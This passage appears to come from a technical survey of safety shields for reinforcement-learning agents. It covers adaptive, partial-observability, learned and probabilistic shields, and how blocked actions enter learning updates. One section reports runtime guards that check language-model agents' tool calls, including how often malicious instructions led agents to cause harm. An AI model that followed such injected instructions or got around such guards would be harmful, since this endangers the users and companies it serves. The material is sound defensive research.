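By default, the shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 percent. If no action qualifies, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. At the start, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield uses this fallback nearly all the time.

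Early caution can prevent the shield from improving. Suppose the data put the risk of crossing a bridge between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the bridge. The agent then collects no new data about the crossing, so the interval never narrows and the bridge stays blocked, even if the true risk is 10 percent. An optimistic shield would use the lower figure and let the agent cross, which would provide the missing data.

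The method avoids this by having the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5 percent of steps. When the experimenters limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had accepted one route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes. But because the shield doesn't check the random actions, training is no longer strictly safe.

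The guarantee for the remaining steps depends on how the algorithm calculates the intervals. One option gives intervals that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, but it needs so much data that the shield sometimes keeps using its fallback. The default narrows the intervals faster, and they approach the true probabilities in the long run, but there is no guarantee after any finite number of episodes.

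The experimenters trained 100 agents for each setting. With the default settings, the final policies trained with the adaptive shield broke the safety rule in between 0 and 8.3 percent of runs, depending on the environment. The shield made the largest difference where riskier behavior earned more reward. In one environment, the more rewarding of two roads carried a small risk at each of 100 steps, and the shield reduced the share of runs with an accident from 40 percent to zero. In another, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced that share from 99 percent to about 4 percent, but the average reward also fell from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the average reward was 19.9 at a similar level of safety, so imprecise estimates caused about half of the loss.

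A cautious shield did not always make the agent safer. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the cautious shield's policies were unsafe in 8.3 percent of runs, above the 5 percent limit for a single action. The agent had found a mediocre route early and gathered data about it, which narrowed the intervals for that route. Better routes still had wide intervals, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre one. Optimistic shields, which let the agent explore more, led to safer policies in this simulation.

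Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 did not solve the problem either. It raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5 to 9.7 percent in one environment, but raised the reward by more than a third in another.

### Tracking states the agent can't see

So far, the shield has always had access to the current state. Suppose instead that someone moves the robot vacuum to one of two landings that look identical to its sensors. The stairs are to the east on one landing and to the west on the other. If the shield can't determine which landing the robot is on, it has to block both directions.

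Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build such a shield by tracking the set B of all states the agent might be in. After an action a and a sensor reading z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and s′ can produce the reading z}

The shield computes every state the robot could be in after the action, then removes those that don't fit the new sensor reading. If the robot moves north and detects a bookcase that stands only on the first landing, only one state remains and the shield can allow the robot to move west again.

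The winning region now consists of sets of states, and the shield allows an action only if every set that could result is in that region. Checking each state separately would not be enough. The robot can stay safe on either landing if it knows which one it is on, but if walls blocked the other directions, no single move would be safe on both. The shield therefore has to keep the robot out of this kind of uncertainty. Working with sets makes the computation much larger, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ sets. Carr and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to find the winning sets.

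The shield needs no probabilities, because a plan that avoids the stairs from every state in the set works no matter how likely each state is. But as in an ordinary safety game, the list of possible transitions must be complete, though it may include some that can't happen. If the robot must also eventually reach its dock, the list has to be exact, because a transition that can't happen could make a dead end look like a route to the dock.

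### Allowing for misread sensors

Tracking every possible state works badly when sensors are noisy, because almost any reading can occur in almost any state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested a shield of this kind on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The computation found no winning sets, and the shield blocked almost every run from its first step. Such a shield considers only whether a state is possible, so it gives a state with a probability of 0.01 percent the same weight as one with 49 percent.

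Alternatively, the vision system can output a set of likely states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled images to adjust a neural network so that its set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. This probability holds if new images are statistically similar to the labelled ones, but the agent's own behaviour can break this condition. For example, an aircraft that drifts toward the edge of the taxiway sees more images of the edge, where the network may make more mistakes.

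Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by measuring the network's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates don't depend on how often the agent visits that state. Because the rates are estimated from limited data, the method again uses Clopper–Pearson intervals and calculates a range for the probability of being in each state.

Their worked example has two states. Suppose these are a hallway, where the robot can safely move east, and the top of the stairs, where it can't. The shield starts with a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 that the robot is in the hallway. The sensor then reports "hallway", which it does with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the hallway and 0.2 to 0.4 at the top of the stairs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a lowest value of

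0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the most favourable figures give 0.87. If the designers require a probability of at least 0.6 that an action is safe, the shield still blocks east.

The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. If each action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the agent in the safe region with probability at least γ, then the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, this lower bound is only 0.36. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, but they may not if the light or weather is unlike anything in the labelled data.

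In 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps each, 25.5 percent left the safe region under this shield, and another 21.5 percent got stuck because the shield blocked every action. With a shield that used single estimates instead of intervals, more runs left the safe region (35.5 percent) but fewer got stuck (15.5 percent). In a separate comparison, the shield based on sets of likely states reduced failures to 12.5 percent but got stuck in 85.5 percent of runs. On this task, the shields prevented failures mostly by stopping the aircraft. The amount of information the sensors provided mattered more than the choice of shield. In a pole-balancing task where each reading almost identified the state, every shield that the experimenters could run completed 97 to 99 percent of runs safely.

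### Learning a shield from violations

Sometimes engineers can't list the possible transitions, for example when the agent sees only camera images. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding for this case. The agent trains a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. A second network predicts from the list whether the state breaks the safety rule. When the policy proposes an action, the shield uses the world model to generate several possible futures. If too many contain a violation, the shield tries other actions, and if none passes, it picks an action at random.

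Early in training, the network might classify every state as unsafe, and the shield would then keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the network. To avoid this, He and colleagues start with the shield off and phase it in, which led to higher rewards. The adaptive shield faces the same conflict between caution and exploration.

On a fixed grid with forbidden squares, the trained agent committed 0.3 violations per test episode with the shield and 2.25 without it. On grids that changed between episodes, it committed 4.5 with the shield and 33.7 without it. He and colleagues also penalised the agent whenever the shield intervened, so the look-ahead may not explain all of the improvement. During training on the changing grids, the shielded agent committed about 14,000 violations, compared with 15,300 for the unshielded agent. A shield that used the simulator itself to look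 ahead allowed no violations on either kind of grid, in training or in testing, but its agents earned less reward.

The learned shield's predictions are only as good as its world model, and no theorem limits their error. The agent also has to enter unsafe states during training so that the network can learn to recognise them, unless the network can be trained on suitable data beforehand. For a robot beside a real staircase, this removes one of the main reasons to use a shield, which is to prevent falls during training.

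Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of agents that have no model or written specification, only a signal when an action breaks a rule. Suppose two robots face a narrow doorway. Either may go through, but they will collide if both do. Each robot needs its own list of allowed actions, and any combination of choices from the two lists must be safe. Melcer and colleagues train a network to score each robot's actions and allow those that score above 0.5. They design the network so that a joint action can't score lower than the lowest individual score in it. If training correctly gives both robots going through a joint score near zero, at least one robot's "go through" must also score near zero, and that robot's shield blocks the move. The design also ensures that each robot always has at least one allowed action.

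In a navigation task and a cooperative cooking game, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. But the method assumes that every state has a safe action. This assumption fails for the car at speed 3 with 3 cells left, where a fall is already unavoidable. The learned shield detects actions that cause harm immediately, whereas a classical shield also blocks the earlier actions that make harm unavoidable.

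### Checking the actions of language-model agents

Language-model agents call software tools to do things such as issue a refund or change a flight. Nobody has a full transition model of a conversation with a customer, so several recent systems check each proposed call against written rules before it runs. These systems resemble post-shields, but they usually block a call that breaks the rules and leave the agent to find another, rather than substituting a safe one.

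In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A rule may refer to the current state, such as "the order belongs to this customer", or to earlier events, such as "the agent has looked up this flight". The system takes these facts from the company's database and its own event log, not from the language model's statements. It allows a call only if some rule permits it, all requirements hold, no prohibition applies and every check runs without an error. Missing information therefore leads to a refusal. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decision always matches the logical meaning of the rules.

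Tests of the system used five fairly small language models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the company's records. With it they made none, but the design ensures this, so the guard's effect on task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the guard refused calls without explanation. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

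A second test measured how often malicious instructions led the agents to do harm. For instructions given directly to the agent, the guard cut the rate from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the guard in this test let agents read data but not change it, so success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Much of the protection thus came from blocking useful actions along with harmful ones. The exception was telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing data. These tasks succeeded as often as before, and the rate of harm fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

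*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a simpler system, in which short Python functions check the arguments of each call and the contents of the database, without a solver or a full record of where each piece of data came from. Its main finding is that refusing calls can raise task success as well as safety, because a single bad change can silently corrupt the database and make the task impossible to complete. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, the guard with explanations raised success by 4.4 percentage points for one of the five models and lowered it for the other four.

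### Harms that the rules omit

Sankar and colleagues' proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. A language model helped draft them from the companies' written policies, and people corrected the drafts. The proof still holds if both missed a requirement. The rules also cover only the part of each policy that concerns tool calls. The largest of the five tested models judged all the episodes, including its own. It flagged violations of the written policy in 6.5 percent of episodes with the guard and explanations, although the guard had approved every call that ran. Some of these flags were mistakes, and others reflected requirements missing from the formal rules.

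A guard that checks tool calls can also miss harm in the agent's replies. For example, an agent may give a patient dangerous advice without calling any tool. In customer-service and travel tests where the harm lay in the text of the reply, harm occurred in 30.2 percent of guarded episodes and 41.0 percent of unguarded ones.

The other shields in this area have the same gap. Robust and adaptive shields improve the estimate of how likely a forbidden event is, but people still decide which events to forbid. A learned shield can work without written rules, but it learns only from violations that something in its environment detects and reports. Even with a more accurate transition model, people still have to find missing rules by reviewing the specification and testing the system for harms they had not thought of.

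### What is left without a transition model

A classical shield guarantees that no executed action breaks the specification and that the agent always has a safe action available afterwards. A guard without a transition model can guarantee only the first. That guarantee holds for any policy, however badly trained, as long as every action passes through the guard and the guard has correct information. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of these guards, therefore uses "certified" only for fixed rules or explicit statistical assumptions, not for safety in general.

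The second part depends on working backward from future violations, which requires a model of what each action can lead to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that runtime monitors offer guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. Suppose an airline's policy is that no customer may be left without a seat on the day of travel. An agent cancels a customer's old flight, which the rules allow, and then finds that the new one is full. A classical shield with a model of seat availability would have computed that cancelling could leave the customer without a seat, and blocked it. Without that model, someone has to foresee the problem and write a rule that the agent must book the new flight before cancelling the old one.

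This often matters less for software than for a car, because a software agent that refuses to act usually does no immediate harm, while a car at speed 3 can't stop immediately. Some systems also try to restore the look-ahead. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), Pro2Guard models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, and uses it to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. These probabilities can again be wrong, and they depend on the agent as well as its environment. While a classical shield remains valid when training changes the policy, an estimate based on the agent's past behaviour may not.

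## How a blocked action enters the learning update

When a shield blocks an action, the learning algorithm still has to update the policy, and how it does so depends on whether the shield masked the action or replaced it. In continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, the shield usually replaces the proposed action with the nearest safe value, which is called projection.

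### Masking

Suppose the robot vacuum is back at the top of the stairs, where the shield blocks east, and a wall rules out south. That leaves north, west and east for the policy to score. The policy network gives each action a score z, also known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. If the three scores are equal, each action has a probability of 1/3. The mask replaces the score for east with a very large negative number, so its exponential is practically zero. The probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

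The mask changes the update as well as the choice. If the agent takes action c and the return is G, a policy gradient step changes the score of each action a in proportion to

G × (1[a = c] − π(a))

where 1[a = c] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. If the robot goes north and the return is 1, the changes depend on which probabilities the algorithm puts into the formula:

| Probabilities in the update | North | West | East |
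|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (1/2, 1/2, 0) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Unmasked (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

When the update uses the masked probabilities, the score for east receives no direct gradient. The mask replaces that score with a constant, so changing the score doesn't affect what the agent does. The score can still change during training, because the same network parameters produce the scores for other actions and states.

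Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the masked update is a correct policy gradient. The mask either leaves each action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) works through a similar case with three equally likely actions and concludes that the mask becomes part of the learning process.

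A zero gradient also means that the agent never learns to avoid the blocked action. Suppose the robot goes west and the return is −1. The score for west falls by 0.5, the score for north rises by 0.5, and the score for east, the blocked action, stays the same, so east now ranks above west. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training punishes a worse-than-average valid action more than an invalid one. The ranking has no effect while the mask is on, but it affects the agent's choices if someone removes the mask.

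In the table's last row, the agent chooses from the masked probabilities but the algorithm updates with the unmasked ones, a mismatch Huang and Ontañón call "naive" masking. The score for east then does change, but for reasons unrelated to safety. If north and west both lead to a return of 1, the average update lowers the score for east by a third. If both lead to −1, as they might in a task that penalizes every step, it raises the score by a third.

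Huang and Ontañón compared these methods in a simple strategy game where the agent earns points by harvesting resources. Many of its commands are invalid, such as an order to a unit that doesn't exist. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit is valid only about 0.3 percent of the time. Agents with a proper mask reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Naive masking also worked, but on the largest map it needed 49 percent of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18 percent for the proper mask. Agents that were penalized for invalid commands instead of masked never averaged a return above 1 on the three larger maps, whatever the size of the penalty. The masks in this game block commands that do nothing, but the learning update is calculated the same way when a mask blocks dangerous ones.

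### Replacement

When a post-shield replaces east with north, Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent assign the reward to north, the executed action, as usual. They describe two options for east, the proposed action, which are to punish it or to give it the same reward as north.

In Q-learning, suppose the cell to the north is next to the dock, and the last step into the dock already has a value of 1 in the table. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 1 and no reward for the move itself, the entry for north becomes 0.9. If the algorithm gives east the same reward, the entry for east also becomes 0.9, and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If the algorithm gives east a punishment of −1 instead, the entry becomes −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and a greedy agent stops proposing east.

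A designer could also leave the entry for east untouched. The agent's choice then depends on the entry's initial value. An initial 0 is below 0.9, so the agent would choose north. But if every step gives a reward of -1 and all the true values are negative, the untouched 0 remains the highest entry in the row. A greedy agent would then propose east on every visit, and the shield would have to correct it.

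Alshiekh and colleagues expect the shield to stay on whether the agent is punished for an unsafe proposal or receives the reward for the safe action that replaces it. If it receives that reward, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals. Punishment teaches the agent, without a real accident, that a proposal was unsafe, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy never proposes an unsafe action.

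The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions instead of one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and the algorithm can also make an update for each unsafe action ranked above it. With a ranking of three, one step can produce up to four updates. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties for corrected proposals, settled on a worse route. So a penalty can interfere with the task even when the shield already prevents every accident.

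Giving the proposed action the reward that follows it amounts to treating the shield as part of the environment. In that environment, "east" is another way to go north. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that any algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges with a shield, provided that the rule for picking substitutes doesn't change over time and the agent can see the shield's state. In the water tank example, the agent needs the shield's state because the shield overrides a command to close the valve if the valve opened less than three seconds ago. If the agent saw only the water level, the same command at the same level would sometimes work and sometimes fail.

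Policy gradient methods have a further difficulty with replacement. Some shields reject an unsafe action and make the policy draw again until it picks a safe one. The executed actions then have the same probabilities as under a mask, but the usual update uses the policy's original probabilities, as in naive masking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can produce a policy that isn't optimal even if the shield is always right. The algorithm collects data with one policy and updates another, which is only guaranteed to work if the first policy sometimes takes every action that the second might take. A shield breaks this condition because the updated policy still gives some probability to actions that the shield never lets through.

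### Projection and action aliasing

A mask can't list the allowed actions one by one when there are infinitely many. For a continuous action u, the shield instead executes the closest safe action:

u_safe = the ũ in the safe set that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖²

The bars stand for ordinary distance. If the safe set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, it has exactly one closest point. An action that is already safe stays unchanged.

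Suppose the safe range for a steering command is from −1 to 1. The shield leaves a proposal of 0.4 unchanged but replaces both 1.5 and 3 with 1, so those two proposals lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Because of this effect, called action aliasing, the algorithm can't learn from the reward that 1.5 was close to the safe range and 3 was far from it.

When an action has more than one dimension, the shield erases information only in the direction it moves the action. If two motors each have a safe range from −1 to 1, the proposals (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) both become (1, 0.2), but the algorithm can still learn from changes to the second motor's value. When both values are above the range, the algorithm can't learn from changes to either one, since (1.5, 2) and (3, 5) both become (1, 1).

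The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes:

h = w‖u − u_safe‖²

where w sets the penalty's weight. With w = 0.5, the proposal of 1.5 costs 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 and the proposal of 3 costs 0.5 × 2² = 2. The two proposals now have different values, and the algorithm has a reason to move back toward the safe range. A fixed charge for each intervention would discourage both but would not show which one was closer. The penalty also changes what the policy is trained to maximise, which the next section takes up.

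### The shield in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to build projection into training. In the first, the shield is part of the environment, so the algorithm treats the policy's raw proposal as the action and must learn the shield's effect from data. In the second, the shield is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action.

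In principle, the choice does not affect the best achievable result. In both versions, the policy proposes an action, the shield projects it, and the environment responds. The versions differ only in which of these steps count as part of "the policy". Markgraf and colleagues prove that every state has the same optimal value in both. Their proof relies on the policy always being able to propose any safe action directly.

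Even the individual updates are identical for actor–critic methods with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, such as A2C (Advantage Actor Critic). The critic is a second network, trained alongside the policy to estimate future return. After each step, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate for that state, then makes the proposed action more likely if the outcome was better and less likely if it was worse. Neither the outcome nor the estimate depends on whether the records list the proposed or the executed action. If both versions start with the same parameters and settings, their parameters therefore match throughout training.

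The two versions differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action for each state. Here the critic estimates a value for each state and action, and the policy moves in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises. By the chain rule, the update is the product of two slopes:

(change in the action per change in the parameters) × (change in value per change in the action)

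Aliasing can make this product zero in either version. If the shield is in the environment, every steering proposal above 1 has the same value, so an accurate critic has zero gradient there. A policy that proposes 3 gets no signal to return to 1, even if the best action is 0.5. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated quadrotor by training a critic for one fixed state and then taking 50 policy steps. The policy never reached the safe set, and the shield's projection of its final proposal wasn't the best safe action.

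If the shield is in the policy, the critic only sees executed actions and has no flat region of this kind. The problem moves to the shield's own slope. Raising the proposal from 1.5 to 1.6 leaves the executed action at 1, so the slope is zero. For several dimensions, a table known as the Jacobian records how much each part of the executed action changes with each part of the proposal. For the two motors at (1.5, 0.2), it is

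| | Proposal for motor 1 | Proposal for motor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action of motor 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed action of motor 2 | 0 | 1 |

Such a table is rank-deficient because it collapses two directions of change into one. The policy can still learn to adjust motor 2, but it gets no signal about motor 1.

Markgraf and colleagues argue that the shield's zero slope does more harm than a flat critic. The shield's slope is exactly zero whenever the projection is active, but a learned critic's approximation errors can leave a slight slope that happens to lead the policy back.

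### Ways to restore the missing signal

A penalty in the reward gives the critic a slope outside the safe set when the shield is in the environment. It doesn't help when the shield is in the policy, because the shield's zero slope still multiplies the critic's slope. Earlier work therefore added the squared distance to the policy's loss instead. In the steering example with w = 0.5, the added term has a slope of 2 at a proposal of 3 and 0.5 at 1.5, so the correction is stronger for proposals farther from the safe set.

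That slope is zero at 1, so the added term can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe range but can't move it further in. The term also covers only the current step, whereas a penalty in the reward counts toward the return and so also discourages actions that lead to interventions later. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties from the raw proposal. The policy update then uses the ordinary critic's gradient, which passes through the shield, together with the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses it.

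The experiments compare all the versions on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They use the TD3 algorithm for deterministic policies. Each result covers seven training runs with ten test episodes each. The table lists average returns, which are all negative, so values closer to zero are better. For the versions with penalties, it gives the best result across four values of w and, in the last column, across the two added terms as well.

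| Task | Shield in environment | With reward penalty | Shield in policy | With added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without any remedy, putting the shield in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs failed to converge. With an added term, it performed as well or better. The penalty critic did better where the best actions lay well inside the safe set, as in the balancing tasks. The simple distance term did better in navigation, where the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe set. The comparison somewhat favors the last column, which shows the best of eight results, while the reward penalty column shows the best of only four. However, statistical tests found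 that one of the two added terms always matched or beat the reward penalty.

Putting the shield in the policy was also slower, because the algorithm has to differentiate the projection at every update. Training took about 3 to 12 times as long as with the shield in the environment. The ratio was lowest in navigation, which has the simplest projection, and highest for the quadrotor and the building. A reward penalty added practically no time.

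For the quadrotor, an intervention penalty with a weight of 2 reduced interventions from 194 to 46 per run and improved the return. For the pendulum, the shield hardly ever intervened in the trained agent's runs even without a penalty, but a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation, the same weight increased interventions from 84 to 97 per run. Penalizing interventions therefore doesn't reliably reduce the number an agent needs, at least where safety and the task conflict.

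Both placements of the shield gave the same returns for A2C, in agreement with the theory. On the pendulum task, A2C without a penalty scored −177, with 170 interventions per run. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it scored about −25, with less than one intervention per run, but with a weight of 2 the return dropped to −156. Designers who add a penalty have to tune it for each task.

### Reweighting actions by their risk

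The shields so far classify an action as either safe or unsafe before the algorithm updates anything. Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield keeps the probability that an action is safe and multiplies the policy by it:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here π⁺ is the shielded policy. The denominator is the average safety of the original policy's actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

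A short logic program computes the safety probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, the sensors give an 80 percent chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90 percent chance of a crash if the car accelerates toward an obstacle. Accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is certain to be safe, and the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. The overall probability of a safe action is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64, or about 22 percent, which reduces the chance of a crash from 36 to 16 percent.

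A crash is still possible with this method, as *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes when contrasting it with shields that reject unsafe actions outright. Reweighting can't help much if every action is dangerous, and Yang and colleagues prove only that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state, according to the safety model.

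The formula is differentiable, so the algorithm can compute the policy gradient for π⁺, the policy that chooses the actions. This removes the mismatch that arises when a shield makes the policy draw another action. Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. Every safety probability is then 0 or 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary mask.

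When the probabilities lie in between, a rewarding but risky action may still gain probability. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss,

−log P⁺(safe | s)

where P⁺ is the average safety of the shielded policy's actions. A weight α sets how much it counts. The loss is zero if the shielded policy is certain to be safe and grows as it becomes riskier. Because the logic program rates every available action at each step, the update can lower the score for accelerating even if the car braked. A mask provides no such signal. Neither does this loss for an action whose safety probability is exactly zero, because the shielded policy never takes it and the loss doesn't depend on its score.

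Yang and colleagues compared the method with an unshielded agent and a rejecting shield in two grid games and a car race. With slightly noisy sensors, the method led to 51 percent fewer violations than no shield and 25 percent fewer than the rejecting shield, with slightly higher returns than both. The safety loss and the reweighting worked better together than either did alone. In the car race, the rejecting shield led to 18 percent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass beside the car but didn't account for the car's momentum, so the shield's safety estimates were wrong.

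The method needs no transition model because it evaluates only the next step. A designer can write later steps into the logic program. In the Pacman game, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about a fifth. But the time needed to evaluate the program grows quickly, from 0.01 seconds for one step to 27 seconds for four.

### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead by applying the same formula to options. An option is a sequence of actions that the agent commits to as a unit, such as driving to the next intersection. The policy chooses among options, and the shield reweights each one by the probability that the agent can complete it safely.

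That probability is the expected product of the safety probabilities of the steps. If an option takes three steps and each is safe with probability 0.9, the option is safe with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent learns these values from experience with a safety critic, in much the same way as Q-learning estimates return. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the current state toward

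p × [β + (1 − β) × V′]

where p is the safety probability of the step just taken, β is the probability that the option ends in the new state, and V′ is the critic's estimate for the rest of the option from there. In the three-step example, the estimate for the last step becomes 0.9, the one before it 0.81 and the first 0.73. Ascari and colleagues prove that the underlying calculation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

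The critic thus restores some of the look-ahead that a classical shield gets from its transition model. The logic program still determines how safe each single step is, while the critic learns from the agent's experience how one step leads to the next. The critic's values don't depend on how the policy chooses among options, so they remain valid as the policy changes.

Ascari and colleagues tested option shielding in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route in about half of the episodes. On one map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, so it may not stop in time if it brakes just before reaching the pedestrians. A one-step shield detects the danger only when the car is next to them. Option shielding reduced violations relative to that shield by 75 percent with a critic that learned during training and by 98 percent with one that had learned beforehand.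 On a larger map, agents with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal, so their low number of violations is little evidence of safety.

The designers supplied the options by hand, one for each compass direction, and the rules and sensors were free of errors. Options also make a long route easier to find, so comparisons with agents that choose single steps don't isolate the effect of the shield. On the larger map, a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 87 percent compared with an unshielded agent that had the same options. The remaining violations occurred because such a critic can't identify dangerous options at the start of training. Training the critic beforehand avoids most of them, but collecting the data can be dangerous, as with other learned shields.

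## Which objective the training algorithm optimises

The quantity that training drives the policy to maximise depends on whether the algorithm credits the proposed or the executed action and on its formula for estimating future reward. Under some algorithms, the policy keeps choosing a plan that the shield always stops it from completing.

### A road and a ledge

A delivery robot starts each run at a fork. If it takes the road, the run ends with a reward of 6. If it takes the ledge, it earns nothing and reaches a second state with two actions. "Cut" takes the corner at speed and ends the run with a reward of 10, while "careful" ends it with a reward of 4. A post-shield classifies "cut" as unsafe and replaces it with "careful". The example uses no discounting.

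Without the shield, the best plan is to take the ledge and cut the corner, for a reward of 10. With the shield on, the ledge gives a reward of 4 whatever the robot proposes there, so the best plan is to take the road, for a reward of 6. A robot that plans as if there were no shield takes the ledge, proposes cutting the corner, and receives 4.

### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt extended the ordinary MDP to cover cases like this. Their modified-action MDP adds one new part:

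P_A(a | π, s)

P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP it equals π(a | s), because the agent executes whatever it chooses. On the ledge, the shield sets P_A(careful | π, ledge) to 1 and P_A(cut | π, ledge) to 0 for every policy. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and P_A the empirical policy. The virtual policy produces the proposed actions, and the empirical policy describes the executed ones.

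The reward function still refers to executed actions. It assigns 10 to cutting the corner, even though the shield never lets the robot do it.

P_A may depend on the whole policy, not just on its choice in the current state. The definition therefore also covers a robot with a worn motor, a network compressed to fit cheaper hardware, and a supervisor who inspects the network's internal activations before letting the agent proceed.

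### Four objectives

The most direct of the criteria that Langlois and Everitt compare is reward maximisation:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the rewards come from the executed actions. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms work this way. They try out many policies, measure the total reward of each, and build new candidates from the best ones. In the example, they find that policies taking the road earn 6 and policies taking the ledge earn 4, so they select the road. The objective doesn't favour either proposal on the ledge, since both lead to the same result. Langlois and Everitt note that direct reward maximisation is relatively rare, because ignoring the structure of the environment makes the search much harder.

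Q-learning instead looks for action values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same with or without the shield. On the ledge, cut has a value of 10 and careful has a value of 4. The maximum is 10, so at the fork the ledge looks better than the road. The robot goes to the ledge, proposes cut, and earns 4.

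Sarsa, another classic algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, and its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In an ordinary MDP, a′ is what the agent does next. With a shield, it could be the next proposed action or the next executed action, so Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the policy. Once the policy favours *cut* on the ledge, the ledge's value at the fork is again 10, and the robot behaves as it does under Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, which is *careful*. The ledge's value at the fork is then 4, so the robot takes the road.

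However, Empirical Sarsa still gives cut a value of 10 on the ledge itself. If the robot were ever there, it would propose cut. The empirical objective accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current step.

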